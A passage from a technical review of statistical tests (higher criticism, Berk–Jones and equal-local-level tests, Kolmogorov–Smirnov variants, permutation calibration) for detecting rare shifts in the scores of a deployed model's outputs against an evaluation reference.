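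When nothing has changed, the probability that the term for the most extreme output exceeds a large value t is about 1/t², so the analyst must roughly triple the threshold to cut the significance level to a tenth. The simulated thresholds in the table follow this pattern, with about 10 at the 1% level and about 30 at 0.1%.

A monitor that runs daily or watches many scores needs a low significance level for each test, and the defect is serious at low levels. With 1,000 outputs, six in the top 0.1% of the reference distribution trigger an alarm at the 5% level, but it takes 11 in that range at the 1% level and about 32 at the 0.1% level. The seven outputs in the example would usually go undetected at either of the lower levels, although a test that counts outputs above a cut-off fixed in advance gives them a p-value of 8 in 100,000.

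The loss of power also appears when the changed outputs are more numerous. Li and Siegmund compared HC* with a modified version of a statistic that Berk and Jones proposed in 1979, which measures each gap by a likelihood ratio instead of a standardised difference. Both have the same detection boundary. With 1,000 observations and a level of 1%, the results were:

| Change | Power, HC* | Power, modified Berk–Jones |
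|---|---|---|
| 2% shifted by 2.5 standard deviations | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 0.5% shifted by 4 standard deviations | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Li and Siegmund explain that HC* gets most of its power from the single most extreme observation. This works for about five large changes but ignores much of the evidence from 20 moderate ones. Tests with equal local levels address this by giving every position the same chance of a false alarm.

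### Leaving out the smallest values

Donoho and Jin proposed their own remedy in 2004, a variant called HC⁺ that takes the maximum only over positions where u₍ᵢ₎ is at least 1/n. They reasoned that the few smallest values of u are irrelevant for shifts with r below 1/4, because the best evidence lies away from the extremes. HC⁺ lowers the critical value for 1,000 outputs from 4.77 to 3.17 at the 5% level, and from 30.27 to 5.03 at the 0.1% level. It also makes the asymptotic formula reasonably accurate.

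In HC⁺, the extreme outputs still count towards the rank i of the outputs above them. In the running example, all seven extreme outputs have u at or below 1/n, so the first usable position is normally the eighth. The test raises an alarm at that position if the eighth smallest u is below about 0.0027, which happens in about 82% of samples. The eighth output is then an ordinary one, and nearly all the evidence for the alarm comes from the seven extreme outputs ranked before it.

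HC⁺ loses sensitivity to a very small number of extreme outputs. With 1,000 outputs and a critical value of 3.17, an alarm requires at least five outputs in the top 0.13% of the reference distribution. Three outputs more toxic than anything the model produced at evaluation would not be enough on their own, however extreme, whereas HC* would raise an alarm at the first. A team that worries about isolated extreme outputs should therefore run the maximum test alongside HC⁺ and split the permitted level between the two.

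Qiu (2025), in *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation*, examined earlier versions of the test that restrict the range of cut-offs at both ends. Leaving out the larger cut-offs slightly reduces power against moderately rare changes, but leaving out a band of the smallest ones that extends well above 1/n severely reduces power against very rare changes.

### What the guarantee assumes

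The proof that higher criticism reaches the detection boundary assumes that the scores follow a normal mixture, that they are independent, and that the analyst knows the reference distribution exactly.

The normal mixture is perhaps the least troublesome of these, because it affects only power. The critical values are the same for every continuous score. Donoho and Jin obtained the same boundary for a signal-detection problem in which unchanged scores follow an exponential distribution. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, extended the result to a broad family of distributions. The boundary's shape depends on the distribution, but higher criticism still reaches it.

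The changed outputs must be in the upper tail for this search to detect them. When the mean of a normal distribution rises, higher scores are stronger evidence of a change, whatever the size of the shift, so the upper tail is always the right place to search. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) considers general distributions, where the most informative region may be elsewhere. In deployment, for example, a fault that made a few responses identical and bland would give them middling toxicity scores, and a search of the upper tail would miss them. A version of higher criticism designed for general distributions appears at first to require full knowledge of both the unchanged and the changed distributions.

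Chan also found that higher criticism is no longer optimal when some observations carry more information than others, as might happen with scores averaged over responses of very different lengths. To address this, he calculates the statistic only for observations based on at least k measurements, repeats this for several values of k, and takes the largest result. His motivating case was comparing large frequency tables with low counts.

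When each output has several scores, treating them as separate entries can waste information in a similar way. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (2021) describes a table in which a rare change affects every entry in a row or none. The analyst can apply higher criticism to all the entries, or first combine each row into one p-value. Suppose four judges with independent errors score every response, and a change raises all four scores by 1.36 standard deviations for each affected response. The average of the four then rises by 2.7 of its own standard deviations, so combining the scores first makes the shift much easier to detect.

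The other two assumptions affect the false-alarm rate as well as power. Correlated outputs arrive in clusters, which can look like a surplus in the tail. Errors in the reference distribution matter most in the extreme tail, where HC* is most sensitive. If the true probability beyond the estimated 0.001 point is 0.003, a sample of 1,000 unchanged outputs will have six or more beyond that point about 8% of the time.

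An example in Donoho and Jin's 2015 review shows how much the null distribution matters. They tested gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and obtained a higher criticism score of 6.1. Simulation from a normal distribution gave a p-value of about 0.00005. (They presumably used HC⁺, since HC* reaches 6.1 by chance in about 3% of samples.) When they shuffled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the score after each shuffle, the p-value was about 0.01, some 200 times as large.

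## Tests with equal local levels, 1979–2022

A test with equal local levels gives every position in the ordered sample the same small chance of triggering an alarm when nothing has changed. It falls between higher criticism and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in how much weight it gives extreme outputs. With 1,000 outputs and a 5% level, the most extreme output alone causes about four fifths of higher criticism's false alarms, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test cannot respond to the 38 most extreme outputs at all.

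Berk and Jones proposed a test with equal local levels in 1979, 25 years before higher criticism. It needs tail probabilities of beta distributions, which few statisticians could compute easily at the time, so Berk and Jones also offered an approximation. The approximation became known as the Berk–Jones statistic, and the exact test attracted little attention. Several groups later arrived at the exact test independently. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues used it in 2013 to draw bands on plots that check for normality, and Gontscharuk and colleagues proposed it as an improvement on higher criticism. Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013), in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*, pointed out that all these proposals are equivalent to the 1979 test. Weine and colleagues then made the test fast enough for everyday use in qqconf, a free package for the statistical language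 R.

### A separate test for each ordered output

Sort the n tail probabilities from smallest to largest. If nothing has changed, the i-th smallest, u₍ᵢ₎, follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n − i + 1, which has mean i/(n + 1). There is no need to work with the beta formula directly. The i-th smallest value is at or below x exactly when at least i of the n outputs are at or below x, so

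P(u₍ᵢ₎ ≤ x) = P(at least i successes in n independent trials, each with probability x)

Substituting the observed u₍ᵢ₎ for x gives a local p-value for that position. The one-sided test statistic, M⁺, is the smallest of the n local p-values, and the test raises an alarm when M⁺ is at or below a threshold η. Since all positions share this threshold, η is the local level of each.

Higher criticism is also meant to put all positions on one scale, but it divides by a standard deviation, which gives the smallest u too much weight. Donoho and Jin's 2008 version gives it too little weight because it uses the standard deviation at i/n instead of at u₍ᵢ₎. This limits the i-th position's score to about √i, so the most extreme output can never raise an alarm by itself. In Moscovich and colleagues' simulations of rare shifts, at least one other test beat this version in every setting.

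### Finding the local level

The remaining problem is to choose η so that the whole test has a 5% false-alarm rate. For the two-sided version, qqconf proceeds as follows:

1. Propose a value of η.
2. For each position i, take the η/2 and 1 − η/2 quantiles of its beta distribution as the lower and upper limits of a band.
3. Calculate the probability that at least one of the n ordered values leaves its band when nothing has changed.
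4. If the probability is above 5%, lower η; if it is below, raise η. Repeat until it is 5%.

The search starts with the range from 0.05/n to 0.05. The lower end is the Bonferroni correction, which would be exact only if false alarms never occurred at two positions at once.

Step 3 is the hard one because neighbouring ordered values are strongly dependent, but it can again be solved by counting. In the one-sided version, all the ordered values stay above their limits exactly when no output lies below the first limit, at most one lies below the second, at most two below the third, and so on. A program can therefore go through the limits in increasing order, keeping the probability of each permitted count and discarding the rest. The total probability left at the end is the probability of no alarm. The two-sided version works the same way, with a minimum as well as a maximum count at each step.

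Moscovich and colleagues published a method for one-sided tests that runs in time proportional to n². A naive version fails at about 150 outputs because rounding errors accumulate. With extended-precision arithmetic, their program handles up to about 50,000 outputs and takes about a second for 4,000. A monitoring team would rarely need to run it, because η depends only on n and the chosen level, not on the reference distribution. The qqconf package includes tables for levels of 5% and 1%.

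For 1,000 outputs and a 5% level, Gontscharuk and colleagues give η = 0.001075 for the two-sided test, or about 0.00054 in each direction. The one-sided value is 0.00122, which is 24 times the Bonferroni value of 0.00005, so the 1,000 overlapping tests need about the same correction as 41 separate ones.

There is also a formula for large samples, which is the same for both versions:

η ≈ −ln(1 − α) / (2 ln n × ln ln n)

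Here α is the level of the whole test. The approximation is poor at any realistic sample size, as the one-sided values at the 5% level show:

| Outputs | Exact η | Large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00246 | 0.00365 |
| 500 | 0.00145 | 0.00226 |
| 1,000 | 0.00122 | 0.00192 |

Weine and colleagues note that it still performs poorly at 10,000 outputs. It gives 0.00125 there, nearly twice the correct two-sided value, and a test that used it would raise false alarms between 8% and 9% of the time. Gontscharuk and Finner improved the formula by multiplying it by a correction term:

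1 − c × (ln ln ln n) / (ln ln n)

They fitted c to exact results and got 1.3 for a 5% level and 1.6 for a 1% level. The corrected formula gives 0.00107 for 1,000 outputs, almost exactly the computed value, and 0.00067 for 10,000. Weine and colleagues checked the constants on samples of up to a million. They kept 1.3 but changed 1.6 to 1.591, which reduced the relative error from more than 0.67% to less than 0.1% for samples between 15,000 and 500,000. Their software uses the corrected formula above 100,000 outputs.

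### An alarm for the seven outputs

In the running example, the seventh smallest u is at most 0.001, so the local p-value at the seventh position is about 0.00008, the same as for a cut-off chosen in advance. This is below the two-sided threshold of 0.00054 and the one-sided threshold of 0.00122, so both tests raise an alarm.

The overall p-value is roughly 0.005, compared with about 0.03 for higher criticism on the same data. The difference matters most at low significance levels. For an alarm, the one-sided test requires six outputs in the top 0.1% of the reference distribution at the 5% level, seven at the 1% level and eight at the 0.1% level. Higher criticism requires six, 11 and about 32 at the same levels.

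These figures also show how much an analyst must increase the p-value when the right cut-off isn't known in advance. A Bonferroni correction over 1,000 cut-offs raised the p-value from 0.00008 to 0.08, too large for an alarm. Allowing for the overlap between cut-offs multiplies the original p-value by about 60 instead of 1,000.

### The Berk–Jones statistic

The approximation that took Berk and Jones's name compares, at each position, the observed fraction i/n with the fraction u₍ᵢ₎ expected if nothing has changed. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

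K = (i/n) ln[(i/n) / u₍ᵢ₎] + (1 − i/n) ln[(1 − i/n) / (1 − u₍ᵢ₎)]

The statistic is the largest value of √(2nK). The one-sided version considers only positions where i/n is above u₍ᵢ₎. nK is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the count if the true rate equals the observed one with its probability under the reference distribution. Li and Siegmund prefer this justification for the statistic because a likelihood ratio stays meaningful for the small counts in the tail.

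For the seventh output, i/n is 0.007 and u is 0.001, so √(2nK) is 3.9. Li and Siegmund's simulated critical values for 1,000 observations are 3.50 at the 1% level and 4.14 at the 0.1% level, so this test also raises an alarm at 1% but not at 0.1%.

The Berk–Jones test applies the same divergence threshold at every position, which makes the false-alarm probabilities at each position close but not equal. With the threshold of 3.50, the local level is about 0.0008 for the most extreme output and 0.00026 at the median. Higher criticism at the same overall level has a local level of 0.0098 for the most extreme output and practically zero at the median. Gontscharuk and colleagues plotted local levels for a family of seven tests that includes both, and those of the Berk–Jones test were the closest to equal. In simulations by Moscovich and colleagues, the Berk–Jones test had similar power to the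 test with exactly equal local levels. An analyst who already has Berk–Jones software therefore loses little power by using it, although modern computers have removed the original reason for the approximation.

### How three tests distribute their false alarms

The table gives one-sided local levels for 1,000 outputs, with each test set to an overall level of 5%. These levels follow from the critical values that Gontscharuk and colleagues report.

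| Position, from most extreme | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Higher criticism | Equal local levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.040 | 0.0012 |
| 7th | 0 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 100th | 0.000002 | 0.000007 | 0.0012 |
| 500th (median) | 0.008 | 0.000001 | 0.0012 |

Higher criticism has a larger local level than the equal-levels test only at the first five positions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a larger one in roughly the middle 60% of the sample. Both older tests have very small local levels at the hundredth position, which is at the edge of the top tenth.

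Local levels of this kind translate into the number of outputs needed for an alarm at each cut-off:

| Cut-off t | Expected at or below t | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Higher criticism | Equal local levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 539 | 575 | 549 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 139 | 145 | 131 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 49 | 25 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 40 | 6 | 6 |

The equal-levels test needs the fewest outputs, or ties for the fewest, at every cut-off except the median. But it is less sensitive than higher criticism to the most extreme output. For that output to trigger an alarm on its own, its u must be below about 0.0000012 in the equal-levels test, compared with 0.00004 in higher criticism.

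No 5% test can keep a fixed local level, such as 0.001, at every position however large the sample becomes. A test whose local levels all exceeded η, the local level of the 5% equal-levels test, would raise an alarm whenever the equal-levels test did and in some other cases too, so its false-alarm rate would exceed 5%. Every 5% test therefore has at least one local level no higher than η and, by the same reasoning, at least one no lower than η. Gontscharuk and colleagues proved that even the largest local level of higher criticism tends to zero as the sample grows. Since η cannot exceed that largest level, η also tends to zero, and so does the smallest local level of any other 5% test.

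In practice, the local level η declines slowly as the number of outputs grows. For the two-sided test, the corrected formula gives 0.00107 with 1,000 outputs and 0.00037 with a million.

### Why equal local levels do not give equal power

A local level is the probability of a false alarm at one position when the distribution has not changed. The power to detect a change depends on where the changed outputs fall and how much the count varies there. Six extra outputs in the top 0.1% of the reference distribution raise an alarm because they increase the expected count from one to seven. Six extra outputs in the upper half increase it only from 500 to 506, and an alarm there requires 549, even though both positions have the same local level. Power also depends on the dependence between positions, because a broad shift moves hundreds of neighbouring values together and gives the test many overlapping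 chances to detect it.

Gontscharuk and colleagues compared the three tests' exact local levels and critical values at finite sample sizes, but did not simulate power. They concluded that equal local levels are a good choice when the analyst does not know what kind of change to expect. Moscovich and colleagues tested this more directly with simulations.

Their first comparison used 100 normally distributed values and a two-sided level of 1%. When the mean changed, the equal-levels test had about the same power as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The integral form of the Anderson–Darling test was more powerful than both, and the two-sided version of higher criticism had almost no power. When the variance changed, which mostly affects the tails, the equal-levels test was the most powerful throughout. Higher criticism performed badly even here, and had almost no power to detect a fall in variance.

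They trace this to the first position, which raises higher criticism's critical value above 10 at the 1% level. A sample in which half the values have u at or below 0.25 scores only 5.8 at the median and would not trigger an alarm there, although its local p-value is below one in ten million.

The second comparison tested for rare shifts at a 5% level, with samples of 1,000 and 10,000. It used a grid of shift sizes and fractions of changed values, and included the sum of the scores, their maximum, higher criticism and the one-sided equal-levels test. Moscovich and colleagues called a test a clear winner when each of the others missed at least 10% more of the shifts. The sum won when many values changed slightly. Higher criticism won when very few values changed a lot, and the maximum did nearly as well there. The equal-levels test won in between, where the changed values are neither numerous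 enough to move the mean nor extreme enough to stand out individually.

Li and Siegmund's simulations show the size of the trade-off. The simulations did not include the exact equal-levels test, but the Berk–Jones statistic is a close substitute. HC* is the original higher criticism statistic, and HC⁺ leaves out values of u below 1/n. Shifts are averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Sample size | Level | Changed values | HC* | HC⁺ | Berk–Jones |
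|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2%, shifted by 5 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5%, shifted by 2 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.1%, shifted by 4 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.3%, shifted by 3 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 0.1%, shifted by 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

When the Berk–Jones test is beaten, it trails by six or seven percentage points, whereas HC* can trail by nearly 70. HC⁺ does well against the more common changes but misses most of the rarest. These results seem to strongly favor the Berk–Jones or equal-levels test for a monitor that must rely on one test when the type of change isn't known in advance.

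Moscovich and colleagues proved that the equal-levels test reaches the same detection boundary as higher criticism, for the normal mixture and for a wider class of changed distributions. But their simulations with 10,000 values show that both tests can fall well short of the likelihood ratio test.

### Locating the change on a quantile plot

A quantile plot, usually called a Q-Q plot, makes an alarm more useful by showing which part of the distribution caused it. It plots each ordered value against the value expected at that position. If nothing has changed, the points lie close to a diagonal line. The limits from step 2 of the algorithm form a band around this line, and the test raises an alarm exactly when at least one point falls outside the band.

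For the seven outputs, the analyst would plot u on a logarithmic scale, because an ordinary scale squeezes the whole tail into one corner. The seventh point has an expected value of 0.007 and an observed value of at most 0.001, below the band's lower limit of about 0.0014. If the seven are spread evenly below 0.001, the sixth and seventh points lie clearly outside the band, and the points soon return to it as the ordinary outputs begin. The analyst would therefore have reason to start with the top 0.1% of scores and read those seven outputs first. Any one of them could still be normal, since one of the seven would be expected even without a change.

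In an example from Weine and colleagues, the choice of band decides the outcome. They generated 100 regression residuals from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared them with a normal distribution. Points in both tails fell outside the equal-levels band, but all the points stayed within the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, which is much too wide at the ends.

The paper's second example uses 10,000 p-values from a genetic study of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease. It shows an excess of moderately small values instead of a few very small ones. The paper interprets this as a sign of many genetic variants with small effects. In a monitored model, the equivalent pattern would point to a mild change affecting many outputs, not a severe fault in a few. With samples of this size, the band is so narrow that readers can hardly distinguish it from the diagonal, so the paper recommends plotting the difference between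 observed and expected values instead.

These bands apply to one score at a time. *Beta-trees for testing multivariate goodness-of-fit and localizing deviations from a model* (2026) extends the idea to several variables by dividing the space into rectangles and comparing each rectangle's probability with the model's prediction.

### Estimated reference parameters

All these calculations assume that the analyst knows the reference distribution. In practice she may know only its general shape, for instance that the scores are normally distributed, and have to estimate the mean and standard deviation. Weine and colleagues measured the effect on the equal-levels test by simulating 10,000 normal samples at each of three sample sizes. They estimated the parameters from the same sample that they then tested, at a nominal level of 5%, and found these false-alarm rates:

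| Estimates of centre and spread | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 9.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Median and Qₙ | 2.8% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Median and Sₙ | 4.3% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| True values | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

Qₙ and Sₙ are measures of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The package uses the median and Sₙ by default because they give nearly the right level.

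Using the sample mean and standard deviation makes the test far too cautious, as it does the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, the test rejects too often. This is because the median absolute deviation is a noisy estimate of spread, and an error in the spread stretches or compresses both tails. More data does not fix this, because the estimation error and the width of the band shrink about equally fast. The false rejection rate is 9.6% with 100 values and 10.4% with 10,000.

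The good result for Sₙ does not carry over to a monitor that estimates the parameters from a separate evaluation sample, because the errors in the fitted curve are then independent of the deployed scores and can only add to the discrepancy. Suppose the evaluation sample holds 1,000 normally distributed scores, and its mean and standard deviation are each one standard error too low. The point that should cut off the top 0.1% then cuts off 0.14%. Even when nothing has changed, this makes it about five times as likely that six or more outputs will fall beyond that point.

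Even this calculation assumes a normal distribution far into the tail, which would rarely hold for toxicity ratings or log-probabilities. The alternative is to compare the deployed scores directly with the reference scores, without assuming a shape for either. This requires new local levels that depend on the sizes of both samples.

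## Testing against a finite reference sample, 2011–2026

A two-sample test compares the deployed scores directly with the reference scores. Both samples now vary by chance, so raising an alarm requires more evidence. Below, the reference sample has m outputs and the deployment sample has n.

At a cut-off chosen in advance, the permutation p-value for the seven extreme outputs in the running example depends heavily on the size of the reference sample. In the table, 1 in 1,000 reference outputs always lies beyond the cut-off:

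| Reference outputs | Beyond the cut-off | p-value for seven deployed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Rate known exactly | – | 0.00008 |

Power also falls. If the true deployment rate is 7 in 1,000, a 5% test at this one cut-off detects the shift about 57% of the time with 1,000 reference outputs, compared with 92% when the reference rate is known.

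Collecting more deployed outputs does not solve the problem. Suppose the analyst had so many that she knew the deployment rate was exactly 7 in 1,000. A reference sample of 1,000 drawn at that same rate would still have a 0.7% chance of containing at most one output beyond the cut-off, so the p-value could not fall below about 0.007.

### Treating the reference sample as exact

Calculating each deployed output's tail probability u from the reference sample and then running a one-sample test causes too many false alarms. For the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a nominal 5% level, with m reference outputs and n deployed ones, the false-alarm rate in large samples is 0.05 raised to the power m/(m + n). The rate is 22% when the samples are equal in size. With 1,000 deployed outputs, it is 61% for 200 reference outputs and 7% for 9,000.

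The error is greater in the tail. An analyst with 1,000 reference outputs might use the highest score among them as an estimate of the score that 1 output in 1,000 exceeds. If the distribution has not changed, six or more of 1,000 deployed outputs will exceed the true 1-in-1,000 score 0.06% of the time, but six or more will exceed the highest reference score about 1.5% of the time, 26 times as often.

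Ćmiel and Ledwina (2025), in *Diagnostic tools for exploring differences in distributional properties between two samples*, report that comparisons at the reference sample's quantiles are unstable near both ends of the distribution, especially when the two sample sizes are very unequal. They compare the samples at quantiles of the pooled sample instead. Ledwina and Zagdański (2024), in *ODC and ROC curves, comparison curves, and stochastic dominance*, give a mathematical reason for preferring the pooled sample. The density of the deployed scores relative to the reference can grow without limit where reference outputs are scarce, which is where outputs from a rare shift fall. Their density relative to the pooled distribution stays bounded because that distribution includes the deployed scores.

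Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, avoid the problem by comparing each observation with its own set of S reference draws. If nothing has changed, each observation is equally likely to take any of the S + 1 possible ranks, and the ranks of different observations are independent. The test sets binomial limits with the same local level at every cut-off and uses simulation to choose that level, much as the one-sample equal-levels test does. A team that has kept the evaluated model could apply this by running each deployed prompt through it S times. But a rank as extreme as 1 in 1,000 requires S = 999, or about a million extra responses for 1,000 deployed outputs. Most teams will therefore use one reference sample for all the deployed outputs, which makes the ranks dependent and requires a two-sample test.

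### The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two empirical distribution functions, scaled for sample size:

√(mn/(m + n)) × the maximum over x of |F_ref(x) − F_dep(x)|

In large samples with continuous scores, the 5% critical values are the same as in the one-sample test, 1.22 for a one-sided test and 1.36 for a two-sided test. The quantity mn/(m + n), where m and n are the sizes of the two samples, replaces the single sample size. It is 500 when both samples have 1,000 scores. Increasing the reference sample to 9,000 raises it to 900, but it can never exceed the size of the smaller sample.

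The test is even less sensitive in the tails than the one-sample version. With two samples of 1,000, the one-sided test needs a gap of 0.055 to trigger an alarm, so the 54 most extreme deployed outputs could all score above every reference output without being detected. With a known reference, the number was 38. Detecting the rare shift in the example with 80% power would require about 72,000 outputs in each sample.

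*Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) shows that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can identify where distributions differ. If the analyst treats it as a separate test at every score, the probability of even one false rejection stays within the overall significance level, even when the distributions differ at other scores. The test still has low sensitivity in the tails, so the paper proposes an alternative with equal false-alarm rates across the distribution, for one sample or two.

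The Kuiper test adds the largest positive gap to the largest negative one. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values of the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Kuiper tests*, describe it as more evenly sensitive across the distribution. But it does not help detect a rare shift, because moving six outputs in 1,000 changes either gap by at most 0.006.

Unequal sample sizes can also make the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test biased, meaning that some real changes make an alarm less likely than no change would. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (Bubeliny, 2011) proves this at the smallest possible level, where the two-sided test raises an alarm only if the two samples do not overlap. When the sizes differ, complete separation is least likely for a pair of slightly different distributions rather than identical ones. This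 level is about 6 in a million with 10 and 11 observations, and with hundreds of observations it is far smaller than any monitor would use. In simulations at the 5% level, with samples of about 10 to 100, Bubeliny found no bias against the same alternative. The test's low power in the tail is a much more serious problem for monitoring.

### Weighting the gap

As in the one-sample case, the analyst can give the tails more weight. Dimitrova and colleagues multiply the gap at each score by a weight that depends on t, the fraction of the pooled sample at or below that score. The weight 1/[t(1 − t)]^ν gives the ordinary test when ν = 0 and the Anderson–Darling weighting when ν = 1/2. They cite Finner and Gontscharuk, who found that power against normal distributions with a different mean and variance was highest for ν between 0.3 and 0.6. Those changes affect the whole distribution, so the result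 is weak evidence about shifts that affect only a small fraction of outputs.

With ν = 1/2, the weighted gap for the seven outputs is 6.0 against a known reference but 2.1 against a reference sample of 1,000 outputs. It rises to 4.6 if the sample has 10,000 outputs, ten of them beyond the cut-off.

Even if the k most extreme outputs in the pooled sample all come from the deployed model, the weighted gap at that point is only about √(km/n). With samples of equal size, the single most extreme output contributes at most 1, however high its score. This removes the main defect of higher criticism, which is that single extreme outputs cause most of its false alarms, but it also leaves the test unable to detect a single extremely toxic response.

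Ćmiel and Ledwina use the same weight but check only a grid of pooled quantiles, with 1,023 evenly spaced points for a pooled sample of 2,000 observations. They plot the weighted gap at each point as a bar and simulate separate limits for the bars in each tenth of the pooled distribution. The plot helps locate a difference, but each tenth has its own 5% false-alarm rate, so a bar outside its limits is weaker evidence than an alarm from the global test.

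### Equal local levels for two samples

Finner and Gontscharuk (2018), in *Two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type tests revisited*, extend local levels to two samples and construct tests whose local levels are approximately equal. Exact equality is usually impossible because the tests depend on whole-number counts.

A simple way to build such a test is to rank the pooled outputs from most to least worrying and count how many of the top k are deployed ones. If nothing has changed, this count has a hypergeometric distribution, the same as the number of red cards in a hand dealt from a shuffled pack. The local p-value for a count of j is

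P(at least j of the top k are deployed) = Σᵢ C(n, i) C(m, k − i) / C(m + n, k)

where i runs from j to k. The test statistic is the smallest local p-value over all k.

The size of the reference sample limits how strong the evidence in the extreme tail can be. If the top k outputs are all deployed ones, the local p-value is about [n/(m + n)]ᵏ. The table shows how many of 1,000 deployed outputs must score above the reference maximum to reach a local level of 0.0005, which is close to the level in each direction of the two-sided one-sample test.

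| Reference outputs | Deployed outputs needed above the reference maximum |
|---|---|
| 200 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 2,000 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 5 |
| 9,000 | 4 |
| 99,000 | 2 |
| 1,999,000 | 1 |

The test uses only ranks, so its result is the same whether these outputs exceed the reference maximum by a little or a lot. An analyst who knew the reference distribution could distinguish the two cases, but a finite sample contains no information about the distribution beyond its own maximum unless the analyst assumes a shape for the tail.

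Finner and Gontscharuk prove that their two-sample tests behave asymptotically like one-sample higher criticism tests with a sample size of min(m, n). At realistic sample sizes, however, the two kinds of test can differ greatly in power. If the true rate beyond the 1-in-1,000 point has risen to 7 in 1,000, and both tests have a one-sided local level of 0.0012, the chance that the outputs beyond that point trigger an alarm is 70% with a known reference, about 57% with 9,000 reference outputs, and only about 7% with 1,000.

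### Calibration by permutation

A permutation test works for all of these statistics, so none of them needs its own theory of critical values. The analyst has to repeat the whole calculation after every shuffle, including the search over cut-offs, because repeating the search accounts for the overlap between cut-offs. If she found the best cut-off in the original data and kept it fixed during the shuffles, the p-value would be too small. With continuous scores and a rank-based statistic, the distribution under shuffling depends only on m and n, so she can calculate it once and reuse it.

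Dimitrova and colleagues compute the exact permutation p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test without shuffling. They represent the sorted pooled sample as a path on a grid, with one step right for each of the m reference outputs and one step up for each of the n deployed outputs. If both samples come from the same distribution, all C(m + n, m) paths are equally likely. The gap between the two empirical distribution functions depends only on the position on the grid, so the test statistic stays below a given value exactly when the path stays inside a certain region. The number of permitted paths to any point in the region is the sum of the numbers to the point on its left and the point below it, so a program can count them quickly. With three outputs in each sample there are 20 paths, and all three deployed outputs score above all three reference outputs in only one of them, so the smallest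 possible one-sided p-value is 5%.

Their program, KS2sample, accepts any weight function and gives at least 14 correct digits for pooled samples of up to 100,000. They also prove that if the weight is bounded, the permutation test's critical value approaches that of the ordinary two-sample test as the samples grow. The proof does not cover the weight 1/√(t(1 − t)), which is unbounded. This does not affect the permutation test's false-alarm rate, which depends only on the pooled outputs being exchangeable.

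### Ratings and other tied scores

A judge that rates outputs from 1 to 10 produces large groups of tied scores. Breaking ties at random makes the usual critical values valid, but two analysts with the same data may then get different results. The path-counting method avoids this by checking the gap only at the end of each group, since the order within a group has no meaning.

Formulas that assume continuous scores give p-values that are too large when there are ties. In an example from Dimitrova and colleagues, half the pooled sample is tied at the lowest value and a fifth at the highest, as might happen with a toxicity score that has a floor and a ceiling. For a scaled gap of 1, the continuous formula gives a p-value of 0.27, while the correct large-sample value is 0.17. The exact method gives between 0.167 and 0.171 for pooled samples of 2,500, depending on how the outputs are split between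 the two samples.

Even without ties in the scores, the statistic can take only certain values. Bubeliny notes that with 50 outputs in each sample, a gap of 0.26 has a p-value of 0.068 and the next possible gap, 0.28, has a p-value of 0.039. A test at a nominal 5% level therefore has an actual level of 3.9%.

An analyst who knows the reference distribution, for instance because the evaluation set is extremely large, can simulate many samples from it, ties included, and compare the observed statistic with the simulated ones. Diouf and Dufour (2026) show in *Regularized Goodness-of-Fit Statistics and Exact Nonparametric Confidence Bands for Distributions* that this Monte Carlo test controls the level exactly for both continuous and discrete data. Their framework covers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Anderson–Darling and Berk–Jones statistics. They also prove that critical values for continuous data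 remain valid, though conservative, for discrete data. For weighted statistics, they recommend a regularised version that prevents very small denominators from distorting the result.

A coarse scale can make rare shifts easier to detect because it has fewer cut-offs to test. Ratings from 1 to 10 allow only nine, so even a Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by just nine. If the seven changed outputs all receive a 10, a rating that 1 output in 1,000 received at evaluation, the corrected p-value is about 0.0007 with a known reference and 0.004 with 10,000 reference outputs. With 1,000 reference outputs it is 0.32, too large to raise an alarm. The advantage disappears if the judge also gives a 10 to many ordinary outputs, because the changed ones no longer stand out.

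### Higher criticism for two frequency tables

Some monitoring data fall into categories with no natural order, such as the topic of a response, the tool an agent called or the words it used. The analyst can count how often each category appears in each sample and compare the counts. A fault may affect only a few categories out of thousands, and the analyst will not know in advance which ones.

Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, first test each category separately. Suppose a category has x reference outputs and y deployed ones. If nothing has changed, each of these x + y outputs is a deployed one with probability n/(m + n), so an exact binomial test gives a p-value. They then apply higher criticism to the p-values from all N categories.

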